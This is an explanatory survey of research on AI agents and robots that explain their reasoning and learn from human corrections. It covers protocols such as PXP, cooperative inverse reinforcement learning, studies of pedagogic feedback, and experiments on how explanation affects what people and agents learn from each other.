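An agent can make the right choice for the wrong reason, like the earlier robot that took the long route because it was a weekday. Correcting its choices won't reveal the wrong reason. A robot could learn the weekday rule from 50 recorded trips. On 40 weekday trips, a pallet blocked the corridor and the driver took the long route. On 10 Sunday trips, the corridor was clear and the driver took the short one. "Avoid pallets" and "take the long route on weekdays" both fit all 50 trips. If the robot learns the weekday rule, the supervisor will approve of its weekday routes until somebody moves the pallet and the robot still takes the long route.

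*Explanatory interactive learning*, proposed by Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting, is an early method for catching such errors. The agent shows its prediction and its reason, and the person can mark the reason as wrong even when the prediction is right. Her mark is then used as training data. If she says that the day doesn't matter, the program can copy the 40 weekday trips and change only the day, to Sunday. The pallet rule then fits all 90 examples and the weekday rule fits only 50, so further training favours the pallet rule. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* points out that the agent never disputes the person's answer or reason in this method.

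Experts were correcting programs' reasoning long before this. The same paper describes PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results for a pathologist. It showed the rules behind each interpretation, and if the pathologist disagreed with either, it had to change its rules to fit the correction. Over about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming experience expanded it from about 200 rules to 950, adding about six a day. By then, both its interpretation and its reasoning were right about 92% of the time. A commercial successor had about 3,000 rules by 2013 and had interpreted reports for about 7 million patients. It helped that the pathologist could read the rules and that the program could change one without relearning the rest.

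### The PXP protocol

The *PXP protocol*, which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* introduces, lets either side dispute the other's reasons. The two sides discuss one case at a time. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The side that receives a message compares it with its own view and chooses the tag for its reply:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
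|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Predictions differ** | Revise or refute | Reject |

When the two sides agree on only the prediction or only the explanation, the receiver tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and explanation both agree with the sender's, it replies with *revise*, and otherwise with *refute*. Two more tags open and close the session. Both sides must use the same standard for whether explanations agree, and a limit on repeated replies stops them from refuting each other forever.

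A short session about Tuesday's route could go like this:

1. The robot opens by predicting that the long route is faster, because it is a weekday.
2. The supervisor agrees about the route but not about the reason. She replies with *refute* and explains that a pallet blocks the corridor.
3. The robot learns from this, gives the pallet as its own reason, and replies with *revise*.
4. They now agree on both parts, so she replies with *ratify* and closes the session.

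A session is *one-way intelligible* for a side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. This session is two-way intelligible because both sides meet that condition. A machine is *strongly intelligible* for a person if every session between them is one-way intelligible for her. It is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if she also revises her view at least once. The last two terms adapt a classification by Donald Michie, whose highest category was for machines that could teach people to perform better.

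Whether a message is intelligible depends on who receives it. In one case the paper discusses, researchers gave the same chemical knowledge to two kinds of neural network. The knowledge improved predictions on 71 of 73 datasets for one kind and on 63 for the other.

### Trials with a language model

In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024), Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues ran a version of PXP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model diagnosed chest X-rays. A database of experts' diagnoses and reports stood in for a radiologist, and another language model judged whether the explanations agreed. In the other task, the model proposed ways to make drug molecules, and live chemists replied to it, first one of the researchers and then two others with different levels of training.

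| Human side | Two-way intelligible sessions, out of 20 | Sessions where the human side accepted the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Database (X-rays, median of five runs) | 19 | 4 |
| Researcher (drugs) | 18 | 8 |
| Chemist with less chemical training | 19 | 12 |
| Chemist with more chemical training | 17 | 7 |

Nearly all the sessions were two-way intelligible, but they give little sign that the human side learned anything. The database that filled the human role couldn't revise its answers. No session with the chemists met Mestha and colleagues' standard for ultra-strong intelligibility on the human side, which requires at least one revision and no refutations.

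The chemist with less chemical training accepted the first answer more often. Mestha and colleagues attribute this chemist's higher share of intelligible sessions to chance, because the model can propose very different plans for the same molecule. But someone who knows less chemistry may also see fewer reasons to object, and the tags aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In the sessions with the database and the researcher, the model changed its answer only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Its performance rose as the exchanges got longer. The sessions with the other two chemists had no such check, so the model could count as having understood a chemist without performing any better.

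### Agreement without understanding

Either side can ratify or revise without understanding the other. In the Tuesday session, the supervisor ratified only her own reason, which the robot had repeated back to her. A busy supervisor could also ratify every explanation without reading it. If the robot were right nine times out of ten, the record would look perfect even though she had ratified all its mistakes.

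Mestha and colleagues count any change in the prediction or explanation as a revision, even if it brings the two sides no closer. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* describes a hypothetical machine that guesses the right answers and explains them with gibberish. Each time the person objects, the machine produces new gibberish, yet the session still counts as one-way intelligible for the machine.

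The definition also misses some cases where the person understood the explanation. The same paper applies it to a radiologist's comments on 30 explanations from a program that looked for signs of Covid in X-rays. The radiologist ratified 17 explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2, so only 17 cases count as intelligible. Yet one of the radiologist's objections was that the explanation didn't mention a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which would be hard to notice without understanding the explanation. PXP doesn't count refutations because the tag alone can't show whether someone disagreed with a message or couldn't follow it.

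The supervisor's most useful correction is "Take the corridor, the crew cleared it at nine." It contradicts both the robot's route and the robot's reason for it, so under PXP's strict rules it counts as a rejection and the session fails. Mestha and colleagues avoid this by allowing rejections only after a set number of messages.

A better test would be to see how each side handles a new case, such as a Tuesday without a pallet. The robot should now take the corridor, and the supervisor should be able to predict that it will.

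### Repairing a robot's picture of the room

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a person and a robot work together to repair a specific fault. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. It stores the kinds of object it knows, the objects it can currently locate, and the conditions that each action requires. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model searches these records and gives one of five answers:

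| What the robot finds | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know this kind of object | A toy pineapple |
| It knows the object but hasn't located one here | A purple mug |
| It has never learned the action | Cutting an apple |
| A condition for the action isn't met | It can't pour from a flask that it believes it isn't holding |
| There is no difference | It can pick up the apple after all |

The user can then dispute the answer. If she insists there is a mug, the model looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't work, she steers the arm to the mug and the robot adds it to its records. If the robot says the microwave is closed and she replies that it is open, the robot updates its record. But teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often takes an expert.

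The researchers ran 40 situations three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time, and 78% of its suggestions for recovery were right. The same language model did considerably worse with only the camera image, so access to the robot's records mattered. Some of the errors came from unusual names in the records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a dictionary of these names raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92%.

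On the real robot, the experimenters gave the commands themselves, so the tests don't show whether the robot's intended users would understand its explanations or be able to correct it.

### Making the person's own reasoning visible

Unlike the wheelchair user, who corrects simple facts about a room, someone planning a holiday has reasons that depend on one another and that she may never have put into words. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning assistant that draws these reasons as a diagram. A language model picks out the user's beliefs, preferences, constraints and facts from the conversation and links them. For example, group size affects the type of accommodation, which affects the budget. If she says she prefers cheap hotels but would pay more for one with verified reviews, the diagram can show when the second preference overrides the first.

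She can correct one item or link without describing the whole trip again. The program makes small changes at once and asks her to approve those that would affect much of the plan. It also asks her at most one question per turn about its own doubts. To choose the question, it gives each group of linked reasons $m$ a score:

$$I(m)=\alpha_u\,\text{Unc}(m)+\alpha_s\,\text{Cent}(m)+\alpha_c\,(1-\text{Cov}(m))+\alpha_t\,\text{Risk}(m).$$

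The score is higher when the program is uncertain about the group (Unc), the group is central to the diagram (Cent), little evidence supports it (low Cov), or it might not carry over from an earlier task (Risk). The $\alpha$s are fixed weights. The program asks about the group with the highest score if that score passes a threshold.

CogInstrument keeps its suggestions separate from the user's reasoning. If the language model suggests a museum, the museum can go into the draft plan, but it enters the diagram of the user's reasons only after she confirms it. Otherwise, the program could later treat its suggestion as something she wanted.

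Twelve people planned trips or personal routines with CogInstrument and with an ordinary chat program that used the same model, GPT-5.3. Over 17 questions, they rated CogInstrument 5.8 out of 7 on average and the chat program 3.3. The largest difference was in how much they felt the answers took their reasons into account. One participant cleared up a misunderstanding by changing a link from "constraint" to "support". Ratings of general usability and total workload didn't differ significantly, although people found CogInstrument more mentally demanding.

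These ratings record impressions. They don't show that the plans were better or that the diagrams matched how people had reasoned. One participant said the diagram had clarified and even strengthened their thinking. Given Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the stockings, the diagram may have supplied plausible reasons rather than uncovered the participant's own.

Hegemann (2020), in *Reciprocal Explanations*, studied a simpler exchange with 16 professional designers making mood boards, collages of images that help set the direction of a design. The software explained its suggestions and occasionally asked a designer why an image belonged on the board, then adjusted its strategy to the answer. Being able to give reasons helped designers reflect on their choices, so explaining may help the person as well as the agent.

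### Corrections the agent cannot represent

Even a clear and accurate correction fails if the agent has no way to represent it, as in the earlier case of a supervisor who cares about noise. Suppose she takes the long route on six trips out of ten, always during meetings in the room beside the corridor. If the robot considers only time and safety, starts from even odds and assumes that $\beta$ is 0.5, it ends up 98% sure that she cares about safety.

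Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Andreea Bobu and colleagues on detecting such gaps when robots learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. The Boltzmann model offers one way to detect them. If the robot estimates $\beta$ together with the supervisor's goal, the goal of safety fits her choices best when $\beta$ is about 0.1, which means that she chooses almost at random. She may be careless, or her real goal may not be on the robot's list. In either case, the robot should learn less from her choices and ask her about them.

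If she answers that the noise disturbs the meetings, someone can add noise to the list. At $\beta=0.5$, the hypothesis that she avoids the corridor during meetings makes her ten choices more than 200 times as likely as the best-fitting safety hypothesis does. Without her answer, the robot could have connected her choices with the meetings only if it had a record of the meetings, and even then it might have needed many more trips.

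A language model can hide this problem by matching a person's words to the nearest thing in its records. In an early trial of the assistive robot, the model concluded that the robot had located a "greenish mug" because its records included a green apple. A failed search, as with the toy pineapple, is safer because the robot can then tell the user that it doesn't recognize the object.

### When the person is wrong

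A person with limited time and memory will sometimes correct an agent that was right. Many of these systems don't account for this. PEIRS had to accept every correction, and the X-ray experiment treated the database as always right. If a user of the assistive robot wrongly says the microwave is open, the robot records it as open and could push a mug against the closed door.

Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, makes this assumption explicit in a formal account of how a user corrects an agent. The agent needs help when

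$$\Sigma\models[\delta]\phi\quad\text{but}\quad\Sigma\not\models[\delta]K\phi.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the background theory, $\delta$ is a sequence of actions, and $K\phi$ means that the agent knows $\phi$. The theory implies that $\phi$ will be true after the actions, but not that the agent will know it. The user can supply a missing fact or suggest a change to the plan. In the warehouse, she could tell the robot that the corridor is clear, or tell it to look into the corridor first. Belle treats the user's knowledge as the truth, which keeps the logic simple but doesn't allow for the user being mistaken.

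An agent can treat her correction as evidence instead. Suppose, as before, that the robot's map shows a pallet and that such entries are right 70% of the time. The supervisor says that the corridor is clear. If she is right about such things 90% of the time, whether the corridor is clear or blocked, then

$$P(\text{clear}\mid\text{she says clear})=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1}=0.79.$$

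The corridor takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 20 if the robot has to turn back, so it now takes 12.1 minutes on average. The long route takes 14, so the robot should do as she says. If she is distracted and right only 60% of the time, the chance that the corridor is clear falls to 39% and the corridor's average time rises to 16.1 minutes. The robot should follow her advice only if she is right more than 78% of the time.

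The agent could also check the corridor itself. If looking takes one minute and settles the question, the trip takes 11.8 minutes on average with the reliable supervisor and 13.4 with the distracted one. In both cases, checking is better than believing the supervisor or ignoring her.

If the robot finds the pallet still there, it must be able to disagree with her. PXP allows this because the person and the machine can each refute the other. Her reason can also help the robot judge how far to trust her before it sets off. For example, it should give more weight to "I walked past a minute ago" than to "it's usually clear by now".

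## Systems that explain and learn at the same time

People may act differently when they know that an agent is learning from them. Suppose the supervisor wants the robot to stay out of the corridor during meetings. On a quiet morning, she steers it up to the corridor, stops, turns it round and sends it the long way. The detour takes longer than necessary, so the robot can infer that she is trying to communicate something. Her demonstration is an example of *pedagogical feedback*, which a person chooses in order to teach the agent, not only to show what she prefers at that moment.

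### When only the person knows the goal

Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goal from her actions, much like inverse planning. It assumes that the robot only watches and that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, is a game in which a person and a robot both act and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns the reward. The person has a reason to teach the robot, because it can help her more if it knows the goal.

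This creates a regress. Her best action depends on what the robot believes about her goal. What the robot should believe depends on what she was trying to convey, which depends on what she thought it believed, and so on. The 2016 work avoided the regress by converting the game into a POMDP, the kind of planning problem Çelikok and colleagues used for the overriding driver. But this conversion requires both players to be perfectly rational and to agree on their policies beforehand.

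Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfect person with a Boltzmann-rational one. Let $G$ be a possible goal and $b(G)$ the probability that the robot gives it. She chooses action $a$, and the robot updates its belief to $b'$:

$$P(a\mid G)\propto e^{\beta Q(a,b,G)},\qquad b'(G)\propto P(a\mid G)\,b(G).$$

These formulas resemble those for ordinary inverse planning but differ in $Q$, which here measures how well the two of them can expect to do together if she takes action $a$ while the robot believes $b$. An action can therefore be valuable solely because it changes the robot's beliefs. She is *pedagogic* because she takes this into account, and the robot is *pragmatic* because it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does.

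The two formulas depend on each other because how good her action is depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how good the action would have been for each goal. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, looking for a choice and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

There may be more than one such pair. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red works, but so does pressing red for blue, as long as both sides use the same code. People tend to match the colours, but nothing in the formulas favours that convention.

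### Teaching by cooking

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the theory with a person and a robot in a kitchen. The person wants tomato soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both dishes use tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. Only the robot can purée the tomatoes and toast the bread, so she can't finish alone. In this game, she doesn't tell the robot what she wants.

On her second turn, she does nothing. A robot that assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe fails to work out from this what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to confirm it. It concludes that she wants soup and makes the purée.

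With four possible recipes and a simulated person with $\beta=5$, the pragmatic and pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time. When the person ignored the robot's need to learn and the robot assumed she was ignoring it, they cooked the right dish 46% of the time. At $\beta=1$ both methods did badly (29% and 24%), because someone who acts almost at random can't teach much.

Solving such games used to take too long for anything but tiny kitchens, because the planner had to consider every rule she might follow for turning recipes into actions. With three ingredients, the option of doing nothing, and five recipes, there are $4^5=1{,}024$ such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids checking them all by using the fact that she knows everything relevant. Once the planner has fixed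 how the robot will respond, it can calculate what she would do for each recipe. In the paper's tests with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took over six minutes and the new one about a tenth of a second.

Suppose a person wants either soup or a sandwich, and the robot has to work out which. If she isn't trying to teach the robot, she may start with bread, which goes with both. Under the paper's assumptions about which ingredients she might pick, seeing bread makes the robot only 60% sure that she wants a sandwich. In the CIRL solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can then be certain that she wants a sandwich.

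Malik and colleagues also simulated pairs whose expectations didn't match. The table gives the share of four-recipe games in which the pair cooked the right dish.

| The simulated person | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a perfect cook who isn't teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never slips | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, sometimes slips | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, never slips | 74% | 70% |
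| Doesn't teach, sometimes slips | 36% | 38% |

Whether the person taught the robot made a large difference, but it hardly mattered whether the robot expected her to. The robot's expectations could still lower its success rate, which was only 75% when it expected a careless cook who wasn't teaching but worked with a person who taught.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study, which they call "very preliminary". Twelve people cooked with a virtual CIRL robot and a virtual robot based on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Each player had two moves, and there were two to five possible recipes. The CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant overall ($p=0.08$) and was clear only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred the CIRL robot.

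The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other was an "observer" that didn't, but many participants said they behaved much the same way with both. This suggests people teach without much prompting, although 10 of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds and none had to plan more than two moves.

### When the person isn't teaching

A robot that expects teaching can infer too much from ordinary behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows the pavement is always allowed and is learning whether it may also cross the grass. A *literal* person, who is just walking somewhere, uses grass and pavement equally often if both are allowed. A *pedagogic* person always walks on the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

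Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it starts with even odds that grass is allowed and assumes she is literal, the probability drops to a third. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability drops to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was only walking to work, a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even though she never meant to tell it that.

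The opposite mistake is milder. A robot that takes a teacher literally learns too little from her, but what it learns is right. Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any game in which both sides receive the same payoff. Write $U$ for the payoff, $T$ and $L$ for a teaching and a literal person, and $R_T$ and $R_L$ for the robots that expect them. Then

$$U(T,R_T)\ge U(T,R_L)\ge U(L,R_L)\ge U(L,R_T).$$

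The proof takes three steps. $R_T$ is by definition the best robot for a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as $R_L$ does. A teacher adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so $R_L$ does at least as well with her as with a literal person, who doesn't adapt. $R_L$ is the best robot for a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as $R_T$ does. The proof holds even if the teacher is far from perfect, as long as $R_L$ does no worse with her than with a literal person.

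Milli and Dragan tested this on recordings of 60 people who moved a figure around a grid. Tiles of three colours could each be safe or dangerous, so the robot had eight possibilities to distinguish. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other, the teachers, also earned points for how well a later learner did after watching them. The teachers visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped on safe tiles to show that they were safe.

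As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were teaching, although that difference wasn't significant. The robot that expected teaching used a respected psychological model of teaching, with settings chosen to fit these same people.

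Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and find some evidence for this. But letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching didn't help. They also show that a model that better predicts people's actions can lead to worse conclusions about their goals. This matters for the models of human decision-making described earlier, which researchers often judge by their predictions. Milli and Dragan suggest making the robot easier to teach instead of giving it more elaborate assumptions.

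### The scout game

A person can teach a robot better if she knows what it has already learned, and explanations are one way to show her. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, built a system that explains its plans and learns from the replies, and tested explaining and learning together.

In their game, a person commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts can also pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring the map, and collecting gold. The commander's screen shows how important each goal is, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts can't see these weights and start by assuming each is 25%. Some players' missions had one dominant goal, others had two equally important ones, and in one type every goal mattered except collecting gold.

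In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts update their estimate of the weights and move. They can't keep proposing routes until she accepts one, because she would then be controlling their movements directly.

The scouts propose the plan they currently estimate to be best. The questions that would teach them the most are often about the plan they are least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues feared that asking these would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the best plan also shows the commander what the scouts think. If she cares about bombs and the scouts have ignored them in all three routes, she can see the problem and reject the routes.

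### Learning from yes and no

The scouts interpret each answer in two ways. They first take it literally, as a judgement about the route. Let $w$ be the four weights, $f_i$ the results that the scouts expect for the four goals if they include proposal $i$ in their plan, and $f_{\neg i}$ the results if they leave it out. A Boltzmann model gives the probability that the commander accepts:

$$P(\text{accept }i)=\frac{e^{\beta_1 w\cdot f_i}}{e^{\beta_1 w\cdot f_i}+e^{\beta_1 w\cdot f_{\neg i}}}.$$

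The scouts then shift their weights in the direction that makes her answers more probable. For a set of answers $m$, this direction is $d(m)$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a route would gain one point for time and lose one for exploration. If the two weights are equal, she should be equally likely to accept or reject it. With the invented values $\beta_1=2$ and $\eta=0.05$, accepting the route raises the weight on time from 25% to 30% and lowers the weight on exploration from 25% to 20%.

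The pedagogical part assumes that she also knows roughly how the scouts learn and prefers answers that bring their weights closer to the true ones, $w^*$:

$$q(m)\propto e^{-\beta_2\lVert w+\eta\,d(m)-w^*\rVert^2}.$$

The scouts compare the answers she gave with the ones she could have given. If she chose these because they would teach the scouts more than the alternatives, then the true weights probably lie farther in the same direction. The complete update is

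$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,d(m)+2\beta_2\eta^2\big(d(m)-\mathbb{E}_q[d]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[d]$ is the average shift over all the answers she might have given. Since the scouts don't know $w^*$, they use their estimate after the literal step in its place. They also keep the weights positive and make them add up to 100%.

In the example, with $\beta_2=10$, the pedagogical part moves another 4.5 points from exploration to time. The final weights are 34.5% and 15.5%, so assuming that she is teaching almost doubles what the scouts learn from a single yes. By Milli and Dragan's argument, the scouts could be wrong to assume this. If she accepted the route only because it looked good enough, the extra shift has no basis.

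### Choosing what to say

One group of players saw only the proposed routes. A second group also got a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, for example that it was among the fastest 1% of those the scouts had considered. A third group got a full explanation as well, which described what the route would gain and lose and how the scouts' weights had changed.

The program builds explanations from templates. These differ, for instance, in whether they mention a target or compare the plan with an alternative. After each round, the player rates her satisfaction with the latest proposals and explanations. The program treats her preferences as a hidden state that can change during the game, and uses her ratings to estimate that state and pick the next template. It also has shorter versions of messages she has already seen in full.

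So the program adapts its explanations to what players find satisfying. As the first section noted, that isn't the same as what helps them understand, so the study's separate test of understanding matters. Every two rounds, players moved four sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. The scouts never received these answers.

### What the players and the scouts learned

Yuan and colleagues compared weights with *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals form six pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 means the rankings order 60% of pairs the same way, and 0.5 means 75%. The results cover 135 students, 45 in each group.

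| | Routes only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' weights and the true ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Players got better at reading the scouts during the game | No | Yes | Yes |
| When players' reading of the scouts settled | – | 75% of the way through | Halfway |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts learned more from players who received explanations, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. All three groups used the same learning program, so the extra learning must have come from the players' answers. This is direct evidence that explaining can help an agent learn, because people give more useful feedback when they know what the agent is trying to do.

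In the second half of the game, players who received full explanations inferred the scouts' weights significantly better than both other groups. They took about ten minutes longer to gain this understanding, but the scouts didn't learn significantly more from them than from players who received brief explanations.

Players' trust in the scouts didn't differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so players had little reason to distrust them with or without explanations.

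### Why better understanding didn't produce better teaching

Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Players may have been too busy following three scouts and a map to use the extra detail when they answered. Or the answers may have been too coarse. Three proposals allow only eight combinations of yes and no, so a player may be able to find the best one without understanding much about the scouts.

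These two explanations call for different remedies. If players were overloaded, the scouts should say less or ask about one route at a time. If the answers were too coarse, the scouts should say just as much but let players reply in more detail, for example with "yes, but you care too much about gold". An experiment could separately vary how much the scouts present at once and how detailed the replies can be. The slider results give some support to the coarse-answer explanation, because players were able to show that they understood the scouts' weights, which is most of what they would need to correct them. But players had plenty of time to answer the slider questions, so they may still have been overloaded while judging routes.

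The game's design limits how far the results apply in practice. The commanders could see the true weights and could have told them to the scouts in one sentence. The game prevented this to imitate situations where people find it hard to put their values into numbers. People with vaguer values might teach less consistently, or change their minds after reading an explanation.

Full explanations also described how the scouts' weights were changing, and participants were asked about those same weights with the sliders. Some of the advantage may therefore come from being told the answer, which is still a form of transparency but a less demanding one. Because every group had the same scouts, the experiment doesn't show whether the pedagogical part of the learning rule helped. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect on task performance to future work.

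After removing 19 students who failed attention checks, they also removed 13 because their alignment scores were far from those of the rest of their group. This second exclusion could affect the result, because those 13 might include the people for whom the exchange worked worst.

### Robots that show what they believe

The scouts interpreted a yes the same way whether or not the player had seen an explanation. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) argue that a robot should change how it interprets a person when it starts communicating. In their study, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what she is reaching for and helps. This arrangement, called *shared autonomy*, could help people with motor impairments eat or pour a drink.

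In studies with 25 people online and 10 in the laboratory, the robot sometimes displayed the probability it assigned to each object. When it did, people steered less and were more willing to let the robot continue. The researchers conclude that people who can see the robot's guess let it continue when the guess is right and intervene when it is wrong, but the tests they report mainly support the first part of that conclusion.

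They built this into the model of the person. For a push $a$ towards a possible goal $G$, the standard model assigns her a cost of

$$\text{change in distance to }G+\lVert a\rVert,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is how hard she pushes, and considers goals more likely when they make the cost of her push low. The new model multiplies the effort by the robot's displayed belief in the goal:

$$\text{change in distance to }G+b(G)\lVert a\rVert.$$

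Effort is wasteful if the robot already knows where she wants to go, and worthwhile if it doesn't.

Suppose a fork and a spoon lie close together, and the display gives the spoon 80% and the fork 20%. She pushes the joystick with a strength of 1, which brings the arm one unit closer to both. In the standard model, this push doesn't help the robot tell which one she wants. In the new model, the push has a cost of −0.8 if she wants the fork and −0.2 if she wants the spoon. Because she is still pushing, the robot raises the probability of the fork from 20% to 45%, with $\beta=2$.

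When she lets go, however, the robot's probabilities stay the same, because its simplified formula gives doing nothing a penalty of zero for every goal. The robot still gradually takes more control, which amounts to treating her inaction as consent, even though she may just be busy.

Twelve people then used the arm to fetch seasoning, a drink and cutlery. They did each task with the standard robot alone, with the display added, and with both the display and the new learning rule. With both, they needed significantly fewer joystick inputs in all three tasks and gave the robot higher ratings for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The display-only condition separates the effect of showing the robot's belief from the effect of interpreting people's responses to it.

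### Mutual theory of mind in conversation

Agents that communicate with people through words rather than a joystick have the same problem. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) describes an exchange in three stages. The AI interprets the user, the user recognises from its replies how it has interpreted her, and the AI revises its interpretation after she responds. The paper calls this *mutual theory of mind* because each side's view of the other includes how the other sees it.

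The first study tested whether an agent could tell what people think of it. For ten weeks, a virtual teaching assistant answered questions in an online class with about 376 students. Every two weeks, the students rated how human, intelligent and likeable it seemed. Ratings tended to be higher when the students' questions were readable, positive and varied, and lower when they were wordy. An agent could use such clues to estimate a person's model of it, $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$, without interrupting her, although a pattern across a class may reveal little about one student.

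In the second study, Wang and Goel examined how users react when they see that an AI has misjudged them. They interviewed 20 college students and surveyed another 198. Participants read a description of their personality that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately written it to be accurate or inaccurate. Some interviewees who received an inaccurate description found some truth in it, some blamed themselves for the mistake, and some forgave the AI.

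Those reactions undermine the revision stage, which depends on the person objecting. If she decides that the AI knows her better than she knows herself, its error goes uncorrected and she may come to believe it. Wang and Goel suggest that the agent should explain itself according to how each person thinks it works. For example, it could remind someone who regards it as a kind of magic that it is a machine working from a paragraph of text. They have studied the first two stages but haven't yet tested the third.

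*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should stop asking whether an AI "has" theory of mind and instead study how people and AI systems adapt to each other over the course of a project. People attribute mental states to the system, while the system makes statistical predictions about them. On this view, treating these as the same process could make collaboration worse. According to *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), which presents a dataset of people's mental models during collaboration, many language-model agents still respond to instructions without actively inferring what their partners intend.

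### How many levels are worth computing?

A commander who thinks only about her mission is reasoning at one level. If she also thinks about how the scouts will interpret her answer, she is reasoning at two. The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game model her only up to this second level. They assume that she knows how a scout that takes her answers literally would learn, but not that she knows they are allowing for the fact that she is teaching them.

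Adding levels doesn't always help. For example, the supervisor and the robot approach each other in an aisle, and each has to choose the left or the right side. They get past each other if they choose different sides. Suppose that anyone who doesn't think about the other goes left.

- At level 0, a player ignores the other and goes left.
- At level 1, a player expects the other to go left, and so goes right.
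- At level 2, a player expects the other to be at level 1 and go right, and so goes left.

Players one level apart get past each other, but players at the same level collide. Players at levels 0 and 2 also collide, even though the level 2 player reasons more.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found this pattern in agents built on language models. In a repeated game of this kind, pairs one level apart always scored the maximum of 75 points, while other pairs averaged between 0 and 22. In a simple navigation task, pairs one level apart needed about 6 steps, and most other pairs usually failed to finish within the 30-step limit. In the cooking game Overcooked, which had a 100-step limit, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps on average and other pairs took 84 to 100.

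Mu and colleagues therefore designed an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts the partner's next move under each of the three levels and relies on the level whose predictions have been most accurate. They report that the agent coordinates well with different kinds of partner. They model no level above 2, citing evidence that people seldom go further.

Both partners in these tests were programs. Mu and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding that estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. The results probably differ because the tasks give different feedback. In the aisle, the robot sees at once which way the supervisor went and can correct its estimate. When it is learning her goal, it sees her actions but never the goal itself, so it can predict her actions well and still be wrong about what she wants.

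A robot learning a supervisor's goals could therefore start by taking her literally, which is the safer mistake, and look for other ways to benefit from her teaching. It could tell her how it will use her answer, for example "if you reject this route, I'll avoid the corridor during meetings". She then doesn't have to guess how the robot learns, and if that isn't what she meant, she can say so before it changes anything.

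## Effects on trust and reliance, and the risk of manipulation

A supervisor who can question a robot and correct it may come to trust it more, but her decisions won't necessarily improve. *Stated trust* is how much she says she trusts the robot. *Reliance* is acting on its recommendations, such as letting it take the route it suggests. She may say that she distrusts the robot and still approve every route because she is busy. Neither is enough to show that her reliance is appropriate, because that also depends on whether the robot is right.

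### How more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose the warehouse robot recommends one of two routes on each of 100 trips and is right on 70 of them. The table uses invented numbers to compare what happens when the supervisor gets no explanations, explanations that sound convincing whether or not the robot is right, and explanations that help her spot its errors.

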